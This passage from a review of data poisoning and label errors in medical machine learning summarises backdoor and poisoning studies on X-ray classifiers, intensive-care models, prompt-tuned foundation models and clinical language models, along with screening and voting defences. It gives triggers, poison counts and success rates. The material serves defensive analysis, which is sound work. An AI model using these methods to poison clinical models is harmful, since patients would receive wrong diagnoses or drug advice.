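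It is also unclear whether small groups are more vulnerable. The researchers tried three measures of vulnerability. Two were strongly linked to small group size, but the one they adopted was not. Their results for the smallest groups are hard to interpret. When they changed labels for female patients under 20, who supplied only 433 training images, the extra errors appeared among male patients of that age instead.

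Kulkarni and colleagues then tested the poisoned classifiers on CheXpert and MIMIC, the Stanford and Boston collections. The errors among female patients carried over to both, but those among under-20s did not, because fewer than 1% of the X-rays in either collection come from patients that young. A hospital that tests a poisoned classifier only on adults could therefore get a reassuring result and then use it for children.

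### Backdoors in health records and images

Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, planted backdoors in models that predict whether intensive care patients will survive. These models make prognoses, but diagnostic models often use similar data. The dataset covered 21,139 patients, with 17 measurements, such as temperature and oxygen saturation, taken over 48 hours.

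The researchers poisoned 1% to 5% of the training records, or at most about 1,060 patients. Their trigger was a pattern of small shifts in a patient's measurements that followed the way each one normally varies over time. About 57% of the values in the dataset were missing, and the researchers left those gaps unfilled so the poisoned records would not look unusually complete. With 5% of records poisoned, the backdoor worked 97% of the time on average across three types of model. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary patients. The attacker did not need to know which model the developer would train.

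Joe and colleagues used plots and a statistical measure of distance to support their claim that the changes are hard to notice. To use the backdoor, the attacker would also have to alter up to two days of measurements for a later patient. Someone with that much access could often change the prediction by entering worse values, although a nurse or doctor would be more likely to notice those.

In an X-ray, the trigger can be a single mark. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested this on PneumoniaMNIST, a public dataset with 4,708 chest X-rays for training. Tamang put a small white square in the corner of some pneumonia images and labelled them as healthy. With 47 poisoned images, 1% of the training set, when pneumonia images had the square, the classifier labelled 98.9% of them healthy. A classifier trained on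 clean data made this error on only 2.9%, so the square alone did not hide the disease.

Accuracy on unmarked images was 87% both with and without the 47 poisoned images. When Tamang poisoned 10% of the training set, or about 470 images, accuracy on unmarked images fell to an average of 76% and varied widely between the five repeats. Adding too many poisoned records may therefore make an attack easier to detect.

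Tamang's experiment is good evidence that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a small medical dataset with a few dozen images. Forty-seven images is well below the 100 to 500 samples that Abtahi and colleagues gave as the usual requirement. But the conditions favoured the attacker. The images measure only 28 by 28 pixels, far too coarse for a radiologist to use, and the square was as bright as the format allows.

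The square was visible in the poisoned images, and software could find those images too. Activation clustering, a method that looks for a separate group among the classifier's internal responses to images with the same label, flagged more than 99% of the poisoned X-rays at every poisoning rate. It was much less reliable on CIFAR-10, the collection of everyday pictures. When 10% of those images were poisoned, it flagged none of them, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

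*Birds look like cars* (2025) attacked a classifier that explains its answers by pointing to parts of the image that resemble examples it has learned. The paper tested the attack on photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones, using four triggers that could appear in any corner of the image. The classifier's answer changed for about 85% of images that contained a trigger. One version of the attack was designed to hide the backdoor in the explanations too, so a plausible explanation does not prove that a classifier has no backdoor.

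All of these triggers require someone to tamper with a later patient's data. *BadToken* (2025) avoided that by using the letter "L" as the trigger, which hospitals often put on X-rays to mark the patient's left side. When the letter appeared, the attacked model added a harmful suggestion to the report it wrote about the image. An attacker who uses such a common mark can't choose which patients to harm.

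The attack in *BadToken* worked on 49 of 50 test images (98%) after training on 2,000 X-rays. With so few test images, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 89%. The language model GPT-4, rather than radiologists, wrote the diagnoses for the training images.

### Foundation models adapted with a few dozen images

Developers with few labelled images often start from a medical foundation model, a large model already trained on many medical images and their captions. They can adapt it through prompt learning, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only a short series of numbers, called the prompt. The model processes the prompt along with the names of the possible diagnoses.

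*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors this way in four foundation models, using six collections of chest X-rays and microscope images of tissue. Training used only 32 images per class, with 5% of them poisoned, which would be about three images out of 64 in a two-class task. The backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of triggered images. Accuracy on ordinary images usually stayed close to that of a clean prompt, although it fell from 59% to 47% in one X-ray task.

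Besides adding three false records to the dataset, the attacker in this experiment ran the training and adjusted the trigger and the prompt together until both worked. Khan and colleagues have in mind a dishonest company that adapts a model for a hospital, or someone who shares a tampered prompt online. Their results are therefore evidence about the risk from suppliers, but provide little evidence about the risk to a hospital that trains its own prompt on data containing a few bad records.

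Khan and colleagues also compared their attack with older ones that use a fixed trigger, whose results varied widely. The patch attack that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2017 worked on 100% of triggered images in one X-ray task but only 15% in one tissue task. Some of the lower success rates may reflect the model's ordinary mistakes. The patch attack succeeded 37% of the time on a model that classified only 60% of the RSNA X-rays correctly before any poisoning. Khan and colleagues do not report how often the clean model gave the attacker's chosen answer on triggered images, so we can't tell how much of the 37% was due to the attack. For PneumoniaMNIST, Tamang reports that this rate was 2.9%.

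A poisoned prompt can also affect a model other than the one the attacker used. When Khan and colleagues moved prompts from MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, to the broader BioMedCLIP, the backdoor kept almost all its effect. It became much weaker when they moved prompts in the opposite direction. They also tried to repair poisoned prompts by training new ones on a small set of clean images. This reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.6% to 5.1% in one X-ray task, but only from 82% to 66% in one tissue task.

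### Language models

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) trained BioGPT, a language model for biomedical text, on 65,000 breast cancer notes from the Mayo Clinic. They then added poisoned answers that another language model had written to include a chosen word. In one example, an answer about pain recommended mesna, which protects the bladder during chemotherapy, instead of the painkiller Tylenol. The poisoned models used the chosen words much more often than clean models did.

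Automatic scores of text quality hardly changed, but they measure fluency and similarity to a reference answer, so a wrong drug in an answer was unlikely to affect them. The researchers produced the test's 1,936 question-and-answer pairs from only 44 questions by adding synonyms. Das and colleagues also changed the model's internal numbers directly, which is tampering with a model rather than poisoning its data.

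Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, worked with a far larger dataset, The Pile, which is popular for training language models. They replaced 0.001% of its text with medical misinformation. According to their figures for vaccines, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, 2,000 false articles, which cost $5 to generate, increased harmful content by 4.8%. The models' scores on common medical benchmarks did not fall. This attack suits text from the web, where anybody can publish. A false article would not add a false record to a hospital's dataset, but the hospital might adapt a language model trained on it.

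In *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) used much less data to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model on Chinese medical exam questions. They trained it on 1,300 correct examples on other topics and 125 false examples about fever, each with a wrong answer and a short explanation supporting it. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 71.6% on fever questions and from 82.1% to 78.9% on other questions. Training on the correct examples alone left fever accuracy at 79.2%, so the false examples appear to have caused most of the drop. A smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, got no worse on fever questions even with 500 false examples.

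The size of the effect is uncertain. The test had only 183 fever questions, so the drop amounts to 15 questions. The untouched model scored 79.8% on them, but 77.6% when the researchers ran it on different graphics processors. In a separate test, correct examples with very long explanations reduced fever accuracy to 68.9%, which is lower than it was with the 125 false examples. Accuracy can therefore fall after fine-tuning even if nobody has poisoned the data.

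### The experiments compared

The table groups the experiments by their effect, with the language models at the end.

| Study | Training data and model | Poisoned records | Result | What the attacker knows or controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues | Five health-care datasets; six learning algorithms | Records meant to cause chosen or arbitrary errors | Effective, but less so without access to the data | Ranges from no access to full access to the training data |
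| Jagielski and colleagues | Warfarin patients; linear regression | False patients within the range of real ones | Dose changed by 93% on average for 75% of patients | Measurements and learning method, plus the training data or similar data |
| *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions* | Parkinson's disease data; decision tree | Biased records and noise | Accuracy down by 6.6 to 10.4 points | Can add training records |
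| Kulkarni and colleagues | About 18,500 chest X-rays; DenseNet121 | 5% to 100% of one group's pneumonia labels; for under-20s, fewer than 1,071 labels (6%) | More missed pneumonia in the group; no significant overall change | Labels, and patients' age and sex |
| Joe and colleagues | Intensive-care records from a dataset of 21,139 patients; three types of model | 1% to 5%, at most about 1,060 | 97% average attack success at 5% | Training records and later inputs, but not the model |
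| Tamang | 4,708 chest X-rays; small neural network | 47 (1%) | 98.9% attack success | Training images, labels and later inputs |
| *Birds look like cars* | Skin photographs and bone X-rays; classifier with built-in explanations | Images with one of four triggers | About 85% attack success | Training images and later inputs |
| *BadToken* | 2,000 chest X-rays; model that writes reports | Images marked with an "L" | 98% attack success on 50 images | Data for fine-tuning |
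| Khan and colleagues | 32 images per class; four foundation models | 5%, about three images in a two-class task | 82% to 100% attack success | The whole of prompt training, and later inputs |
| Das and colleagues | 65,000 breast cancer notes; BioGPT | Answers that include a chosen word | Chosen word much more common in answers | Some breast cancer data, but not the model |
| Alber and colleagues | About 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words); language model | 1 million tokens (0.001%) | 4.8% more harmful content | Can publish text online |
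| Xie and colleagues | 1,425 examples based on exam questions; 4-billion-parameter language model | 125 (8.8%) | Fever accuracy down by 8.2 points | Examples for fine-tuning |

The attack success rates are only roughly comparable, because *Birds look like cars* counts any change in the answer as a success, whereas Khan and colleagues count a change only if the new answer is the one the attacker chose.

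### Missing comparisons

Only the experiments by Tamang, by Khan and colleagues, and in *BadToken* clearly used small sets of patient data. All three used images and planted backdoors. None resembles the typical study reviewed by Ma and colleagues, which had a table of measurements from 573 patients. Arithmetic like the blood-test example is still the best guide to ordinary errors in a dataset like that.

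Almost nobody has varied the size of a medical dataset while keeping the task the same. Tamang used a small dataset and a large one, but the small one held 4,708 X-rays and the large one 50,000 everyday pictures. Xie and colleagues did vary the size, but they used exam questions rather than patient records. Their results for fever appear below, ordered by the share of the data that was poisoned.

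| False examples | Correct examples | Poison share | Accuracy on fever | Accuracy on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before fine-tuning) | 0 | – | 79.8% | 82.1% |
| 63 | 1,300 | 4.6% | 77.6% | 80.0% |
| 125 | 2,600 | 4.6% | 78.7% | 80.8% |
| 63 | 650 | 8.8% | 77.1% | 78.3% |
| 125 | 1,300 | 8.8% | 71.6% | 78.9% |
| 250 | 2,600 | 8.8% | 72.7% | 76.7% |
| 250 | 1,300 | 16.1% | 73.2% | 74.2% |
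| 500 | 1,300 | 27.8% | 66.1% | 71.1% |

When the researchers doubled the correct examples from 1,300 to 2,600, the 125 false ones lost almost all of their effect. Doubling the false examples as well restored the effect. This fits the earlier explanation that the share of poisoned examples matters more for ordinary predictions than for backdoors like those Souly and colleagues tested.

The number of false examples seems to matter too, since 63 among 650 correct ones had little effect at the same 8.8% share. But the test had only 183 fever questions, so differences of two or three points between rows mean little. The sets with 2,600 correct examples also included some longer explanations, which can lower accuracy by themselves.

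Only Kulkarni and colleagues in the table clearly tested poisoned classifiers on patients from outside hospitals. Khan and colleagues moved their backdoors between models, which doesn't test whether they work across hospitals. A mark that works as a trigger on one hospital's images might fail on another's if the second hospital crops or compresses its images differently.

None of these experiments cleanly compares deliberate poisoning with the same number of random label errors in patient data. That comparison would be especially useful because, if both did equal damage, a hospital could concentrate on reducing errors in general and worry less about who caused them. The formulas for random and one-way errors suggest that a deliberate attack should do more harm.

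Xie and colleagues gave 125 fever questions random wrong answers, without explanations, and mixed them with 2,000 correct examples. Accuracy on fever questions stayed at 79.8%. This doesn't show that random errors are less harmful than false explanations, because the random errors made up only 5.9% of the training data, and even false explanations had almost no effect at a share of 4.6%. A fair test would have used the same 1,300 correct examples in both cases.

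Kulkarni and colleagues could have made the comparison by changing as many pneumonia labels at random across all patients as they changed for under-20s. For a backdoor, the equivalent would be to change the labels of 47 X-rays without adding a mark in one test, and to add the mark to another 47 without changing their labels in a second. The tests would separate the effect of the false labels from that of the mark.

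One experiment could fill most of these gaps. Researchers could draw training sets of 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 patients from the same hospital, then put 10, 30 or 100 false labels into each, once at random and once within a single group of patients. They would then measure sensitivity for each group at a second hospital. They would need to repeat each combination many times because results from 300 patients vary a lot by chance.

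## Why differences between patients and hospitals make bad records hard to find

That experiment would draw its training patients from a single hospital, which keeps the comparison simple. But many clinical datasets combine patients from several hospitals because no single hospital has enough. Differences between the hospitals can make a bad record more harmful, and they make it harder to distinguish from a good one.

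### Classifiers that recognise the hospital

A site signature is a trace of where a record came from that a model can learn instead of the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A classifier trained to identify the source was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It did not need the metal left and right markers, which differed between hospitals. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, about 36 on average were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

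The hospital helped predict pneumonia because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that ranked patients by hospital and ignored the X-ray reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.861. A classifier trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new patients from both combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone, 0.733 on the NIH patients alone, and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

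Zech and colleagues then built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall share of patients with pneumonia at 5% and changed only how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Area under the curve, same two hospitals | Area under the curve, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
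| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more unequal the first two hospitals were, the better the classifier did on their patients and the worse it did on patients in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the pattern is clear. A developer who tested only on patients from the first two hospitals would have chosen one of the classifiers that did worst in Indiana.

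Pathology slides have site signatures too, from the stains, the scanners and the way each laboratory preserves tissue. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, examined slides from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection from many hospitals. Their classifiers could identify the hospital almost perfectly, and still performed well after the researchers had standardised the colours. They then trained models to predict 58 features of the patients and tumours, first with slides from every hospital in both the training and test sets, and then with each hospital's slides in only one of the two sets. Under the first split, 56 features looked predictable, but 20 of those were no longer predictable under the second.

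The models could still predict most features that a pathologist can see in the tissue, such as tumour grade. For ancestry in breast cancer patients, the area under the curve fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to guessing. Some of the genetic features were rare, so chance may explain why a few of the 20 could no longer be predicted.

Newer models are still affected by differences between hospitals. Foundation models for pathology turn each image into a list of numbers, and similar images should get similar lists. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten of these models on 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five centres. For nine of the ten, the 50 images most similar to a given image shared its centre more often than its cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later study by Kömen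 and colleagues, who tested 20 foundation models and found none fully robust, even after correcting both the stains and the models' numbers.

This problem can occur even in a dataset from one hospital that uses machines of the same model. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound. They had images of 153 patients with narrowed leg arteries and 142 healthy volunteers, taken at one German hospital with two machines of the same model. After the researchers corrected for broken sensors, background noise and differences in depth, a classifier could still tell the machines apart perfectly. The disease was much harder to detect, with an area under the curve of about 0.77.

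Bender and colleagues then chose training patients so that the machine and the disease were correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, where one machine imaged three quarters of the sick patients and a quarter of the healthy ones if the groups were equal in size, the classifier's specificity differed by 50 percentage points between the machines. Bias was visible even at 0.25, and they point out that a small study could reach a noticeable correlation by chance. When they balanced the machines, they found no significant difference. The two machines were different versions of the same model, so identical machines might have weaker signatures.

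Limiting a dataset to similar hospitals may not help much either. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, classifiers trained on X-rays from a single region, where the researchers expected fewer shortcuts, still did well on new patients from the same dataset but badly on patients from elsewhere.

### How one hospital's error becomes a rule

Although none of these studies planted false records, they are relevant to contamination because a classifier that can identify which hospital a record came from can learn a different rule for each hospital, including a wrong one.

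In the joint study described earlier, five hospitals each send 120 patients. If 40 of each hospital's patients have pneumonia, and the labelling software at one hospital misses 32 of its 40, then 16% of the study's pneumonia patients are labelled "no pneumonia". By the formula for one-way errors, a classifier that cannot tell the hospitals apart would still answer "pneumonia" for any group of patients in which more than about 60% have it, so it would catch the obvious cases at every hospital.

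A classifier that can tell the hospitals apart does better at four of them, and much worse at the fifth, than one that cannot. At the fifth hospital, 80% of pneumonia cases are labeled as not having pneumonia, so the classifier gives even the most obvious cases there a probability of only about 20%. Test labels from the same software would hide the error because they would be wrong in the same way.

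The X-ray study by Zech and colleagues is a milder case with real data. They attribute Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate partly to sicker patients, many of whom were too unstable to leave the ward for an X-ray. But their labelling program for Mount Sinai also counted a finding as present when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, while the labels from the other two sources were stricter. This looser labelling was therefore part of why the hospital was such a good predictor of "pneumonia".

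The rule may also affect patients beyond the hospital that caused it. At Mount Sinai, a classifier could tell the emergency department's portable X-rays from those of the wards with 100% accuracy. Only afterwards, by looking through the images, did the researchers discover that the two used machines from different manufacturers and that the archive stored one set with black and white reversed. A classifier that has learned to discount images from one kind of machine might do the same at a new hospital that uses that machine. This is an inference, but it would explain a failure at the new hospital that would otherwise be puzzling.

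Every image from a hospital already has that hospital's signature, so an attacker there could exploit it without adding a mark to the images. The hospital's own patients would suffer most, though, and the attacker could not easily aim the damage at anyone else.

### Overlapping groups are easier to disturb

Differences between patients also matter when the classifier learns nothing about hospitals. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* examines why the same attacks ruin some linear classifiers and barely affect others. A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results, and compares the total with a cut-off.

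The researchers tested four leading attacks, adding poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean ones. The four did about equally well on any one dataset, but results varied widely between datasets. Two ratios largely explained this variation. The first divides the distance between the two classes' average scores by the spread of scores within a class. The second divides the same distance by the range of scores a permitted record could have.

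| Task | Error before the attack | Increase in error (percentage points) | Distance ÷ spread | Distance ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| High or low income, from census data | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Photograph of a dog or a fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Spam or ordinary email | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

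A classifier's error before the attack was a poor predictor of how easily it could be poisoned. The email classifier was one of the more accurate ones but by far the easiest to poison, while the income classifier made many mistakes but was hard to make worse. The ratios include only test records that the clean classifier got right, so the first ratio for the income data can be high despite those mistakes.

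They also proved an upper limit on the error that any such attack can cause:

error after poisoning ≤ average loss on clean data + ε × ℓ(R)

Here ε is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of clean ones, R is the range of scores a permitted record can have, and ℓ(R) is the loss on a record that falls on the wrong side of the cut-off by R. Overlapping classes make the first term larger because many clean records lie close to the cut-off or beyond it. A wide permitted range makes the second term larger because each poisoned record can have a greater effect. The limit can guarantee that a dataset is safe from a small attack, but a high limit does not prove that an attack will succeed.

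The datasets were not medical, and the link between the ratios and the damage is a correlation. Still, for many diseases, sick and healthy patients overlap far more than 1s and 7s do. By the same calculation, the invented blood test has a first ratio of about 3.2, lower than every task in the table except the emails.

Pooling data from different hospitals can make a test less sensitive. Suppose a blood test averages 0 units in one group of patients and 2 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If half of each group instead comes from a second hospital whose machine reads 2 units too high, the averages rise to 1 and 3. They are still 2 units apart, but the standard deviation in each group rises to about 1.4. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, sensitivity falls from 84% to 74%, even with no false records in the data.

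The extra spread also makes bad records harder to detect. In a large dataset from the first hospital, a check for values more than three standard deviations above the patients' average would flag anything over 5. In the pooled data, it would flag only values over about 7.2. After pooling, an attacker who stays just under the limit can move the cut-off about 41% further with the same number of records.

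Subtracting each hospital's own average from its data corrects for differences caused by the machines. But if the averages differ because one hospital treats sicker people, subtracting them removes real information about the disease.

### Looking for records that do not fit

Developers who suspect contamination can screen the training set for it. The main methods all look for records that differ from the rest in some way, but many correct records in a varied dataset also differ.

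Outlier detection is the simplest way to look for bad records. The developer compares each record with others that have the same label and flags the most distant ones, such as those more than three standard deviations from the mean. This assumes that good records resemble each other and bad ones don't. But records from patients with a rare form of a disease are also unusual, even when they are correct, and so are the first few dozen images from a new scanner, such as the digital detectors that replaced film at Aachen in 2016.

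Many bad records look ordinary. In the original blood test, a healthy person with a typical value of 0 who is mislabeled "disease" is only two standard deviations below the patients' average. On the email data in the table, combining two outlier filters reduced the error after poisoning from 34.8% to 28.8%, still about ten times the clean classifier's error. Distances also become less informative as the number of measurements grows (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025, *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*), so developers often prefer to use a trained model to help screen records.

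One way to find bad records is to train a classifier on all the records and flag those with the highest loss, meaning the ones whose labels the classifier finds least probable. TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues tested on warfarin doses, repeats this several times. This approach assumes that the classifier will learn the pattern in the good records and fail to fit the bad ones. But it may also fail to fit correct records of a rare disease, because they too are scarce in the training data. With only a few hundred patients, a large neural network may instead memorise every record, right or wrong, so that no loss stands out.

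This screen can also flag correct labels and miss false ones. At the hospital whose software missed 32 of 40 pneumonia cases, the classifier gives an obvious case about a 20% probability of pneumonia. A false "no pneumonia" label then has a loss of −ln 0.8, or 0.22, while a correct "pneumonia" label has a loss of −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The screen would flag the eight correct labels and pass the 32 false ones. Backdoored images can pass the screen too. Tamang's classifier learned to classify almost any image with the white square as healthy, so the poisoned training images would mostly have had a low loss.

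A more direct test checks how each record affects the classifier. The developer removes a record, retrains the classifier, and measures its performance on a reference set of patients whose labels are known to be right. If performance improves, the developer discards the record. Retraining once per record is slow, so developers may remove records in batches or estimate the effect instead.

The results then depend on the reference set. If it has 100 patients, ten of them sick, each sick patient whose prediction changes moves the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points. Removing one of 1,000 training records will usually change no predictions, so most effects are too small to see. A reference set of 50 patients also has a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) of containing nobody with a subtype that affects 3% of patients. Training records of that subtype can then appear useless or harmful, but never helpful.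 Records from a new machine have the same disadvantage if all the reference records came from the old one.

The fourth method is activation clustering, which worked on Tamang's X-rays. It searches the model's features, the internal numbers the model calculates from each image, for a small, separate group of records. It relies on bad records sharing something that good ones lack, so it suits backdoors better than scattered clerical errors.

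Differences between hospitals undermine the assumption that a small, separate group of records is likely to be bad. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, grouped lymph-node images from five Dutch centres by their features in Phikon-v2, a pathology foundation model. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match, the groups scored 0.46 for matching the centres and 0.00 for matching the presence of cancer. Images from the three centres that used the same scanner formed a single cloud, while each of the other two centres formed its own. A developer who searched these features for a small, separate group of bad records would probably have found the images from one hospital instead.

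Filiot and colleagues, who work mostly for the company Waiv, then fine-tuned the model to ignore differences in scanning and staining. The scores became 0.01 for the centres and 0.67 for cancer, although the fine-tuning had included none of the five centres. This large improvement should reduce false alarms. Phikon, an older model, improved much less on the same images. The team did not test whether the new features help to find bad records, and the features could hide some. If one hospital's records are bad as a group, a model that no longer distinguishes hospitals will scatter them among the other hospitals' records.

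### What a screen flags in 1,000 records

Even a fairly accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when bad records are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are bad, and a screen catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 good records, or about 50. Only about 15% of the 59 or so flagged records are bad.

| Bad records in 1,000 | Good records wrongly flagged | Records flagged | Share of flagged records that are bad |
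|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 51 | 2% |
| 10 | 5% | 59 | 15% |
| 10 | 1% | 19 | 48% |
| 50 | 5% | 93 | 49% |
| 100 | 5% | 135 | 67% |

(All rows assume that the screen catches 90% of the bad records.)

For the reasons above, the 50 false alarms are more likely to come from rare groups. Deleting them is therefore likely to do more harm than deleting 50 patients at random, which would be a small loss. If the dataset includes 30 patients with a rare subtype and the screen flags half of them, the subtype makes up 3% of the data but 30% of the false alarms. Deleting everything flagged removes nine bad records, but also half of the classifier's examples of the subtype. If the developer cleans the test set with the same screen, that also removes many of the patients who would have revealed the problem.

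Deleting poisoned records may not fully restore a classifier's performance, even when the screen finds all of them and removes nothing else. Bena and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,525 records of molecules, about half of them musks, after changing the labels of between 2% and 11% of the records from "musk" to "not musk". A classifier trained on clean data found 94% of the musks in the test set. With the false labels, it found 79% on average, and when the researchers deleted exactly the records they had changed, it found 84%. The attack had concentrated on certain kinds of musk, so deleting those records left parts of the data nearly empty. In a collection of spam emails, where the poisoned records were more evenly spread, perfect deletion raised the share of spam found from 80% to 87%, compared with 92% on clean data.

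Correcting the labels would have restored the original data completely. Hospitals can sometimes do this, because a flagged record usually has a scan or a chart behind it. A doctor who needs five minutes per record could check all 59 in about five hours, and the whole dataset of 1,000 in about 83. This is one of the few advantages of a small dataset, since nobody could do the same for a million images. But a doctor can only correct what the chart shows, and finding out whether a record describes a real patient requires checking its provenance.

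### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Certified defences are training methods with a proof that a prediction cannot change unless more than a stated number of records are altered. They work without identifying the bad records. Wang and colleagues discuss one such method, Deep Partition Aggregation, which works by majority vote.

The developer divides the training records into groups by a fixed rule, so that each record belongs to exactly one group and adding or removing a record doesn't move any other. The developer then trains a separate model on each group. For a new patient, each model gives an answer, and the system uses the most common one. Since a record can influence only the model trained on its group, one bad record can change at most one model's answer.

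Suppose a model needs 500 records to learn the task. A dataset of 100,000 records can then be split among 200 models. If they vote 150 to 50 for "pneumonia", an attacker must switch 50 votes to produce a tie. Each record affects only one model, so the answer survives 49 inserted or removed records, whichever models they affect and whatever they contain.

Wang and colleagues count altering a record as one removal plus one insertion. If the developer assigns records to groups by their contents, an alteration can move a record to another group and affect two votes, so the same result would survive only about 25 alterations. If the record stays in its group, for example because the rule uses a patient number that the attacker can't change, the figure is about 50 again.

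With fewer records, the guarantee soon disappears.

| Training records | Models with 500 records each | Bad records that a unanimous vote is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 573 | 1 | 0 |

With two models, a single bad record can turn a 2–0 vote into a tie. The median study reviewed by Ma and colleagues had 573 patients, enough to train only one model. A developer could instead divide 1,000 records into 20 groups of 50, but if 10% of the patients have the disease, each model would learn from only about five people who have it. Bena and colleagues note that some certified methods use more than 1,000 models, but many clinical datasets have fewer patients than that.

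Bena and colleagues also tested voting on the musk data, using 3 to 33 models. Even when they used their knowledge of the poisoned records to decide which model received them, voting found only 72% of the musks, compared with 79% for a single undefended classifier. They attribute this to the small dataset and the uneven spread of the poisoned records. On the larger email dataset, ordinary voting improved results by only 1.4 percentage points on average.

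This kind of guarantee means that the answer will not change, but the answer may still be wrong. If a rare subtype has 30 patients in the whole dataset and there are 200 models, at least 170 of the models were trained without a single case. The models may agree on the wrong diagnosis by a wide margin, and the proof will certify that answer too.

The best way to get more votes from a small dataset is to use models that can learn from fewer records. If the Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when its models learn as efficiently as possible. Wang and colleagues used altered copies of the training images, which doubled the number of poisoned records the method could withstand on a collection of everyday pictures and tripled it on a collection of traffic signs, without reducing accuracy on either.

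For medical images, the natural equivalent is to start each model from a foundation model. If each model needs 50 images, a dataset of 1,000 is enough for 20. But all 20 would share whatever the foundation model contains, including any site signature. The proof covers only the records that the developer divided into groups, so a backdoor planted by the foundation model's supplier could change every vote at once.

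Random groups also do little against a fault at one hospital. If a hospital supplies a fifth of 100,000 records and its labelling software is faulty, thousands of bad records are spread over all 200 models, far more than the guarantee allows. The developer could instead make each hospital a group. With nine hospitals and a 7–2 vote, the answer would stay the same however many bad records came from any two of them. The drawback is that each model learns from one hospital but has to diagnose patients from the others. When Zech and colleagues trained a classifier only on Mount Sinai patients, its area under the curve was 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 on the NIH patients.

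## How one contributor's records affect a shared model

When each hospital trains its own model and each model gets one vote, one hospital's mistakes stay out of the other models, but the hospitals in most joint projects want a single model that has learned from all of them. They can get one by pooling their records, by federated learning, or by adapting a model that somebody else has trained. The method they choose affects how much damage a faulty contributor can do and whether anyone can find the fault afterwards.

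### Pooled records, federated learning and borrowed models

Hospitals pool records by sending copies to a coordinating team, which can search for duplicates and compare how often each hospital diagnoses pneumonia. The team usually can't open the original charts, because the copies have codes in place of names, so it has to ask the hospital about a suspicious record. If each record keeps a code for its hospital, the team can trace a fault to its source, correct or delete the records, and retrain the model. Copies of the dataset that outsiders have already downloaded will still contain the fault.

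In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to the hospitals. Each hospital trains it on its own records and sends it back. The server then combines the results and starts another round. *Federated Learning* (2021), a survey of medical uses, calls the method especially vulnerable to attack, partly because of the "absence of raw data inspection".

Each hospital can still inspect its own data, but nobody can compare one hospital's records with another's. In the invented five-hospital study, faulty software missed 32 of one hospital's 40 pneumonia cases. A pooled dataset would show eight cases at that hospital and 40 at each of the others. Hospitals in a federated project could spot the same discrepancy by sharing their label counts, which reveal very little about any patient.

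A hospital that adapts a pretrained model receives millions of parameters and, at best, a description of the training data. A fault in that data can reach every customer, as in the hypothetical supplier attack. Abtahi and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived when developers fine-tuned the poisoned model. Comparing the answers of two suppliers' models may not reveal the fault, because both suppliers may have trained on the same public X-rays.

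| | Pooled records | Federated learning | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the records | The hospital and the coordinating team | Only the hospital that holds them | The supplier, and anyone else if the data are public |
| Who can check them against charts | The hospital | The hospital | Often nobody, if the supplier downloaded the data |
| How far a fault travels | To the joint model and every later user of the dataset | To every hospital that uses the joint model | To every model adapted from the original |
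| Whether anyone can trace it | Yes, to a single record, if hospital codes are kept | To a hospital, but only that hospital can find the record | Rarely further than the supplier |

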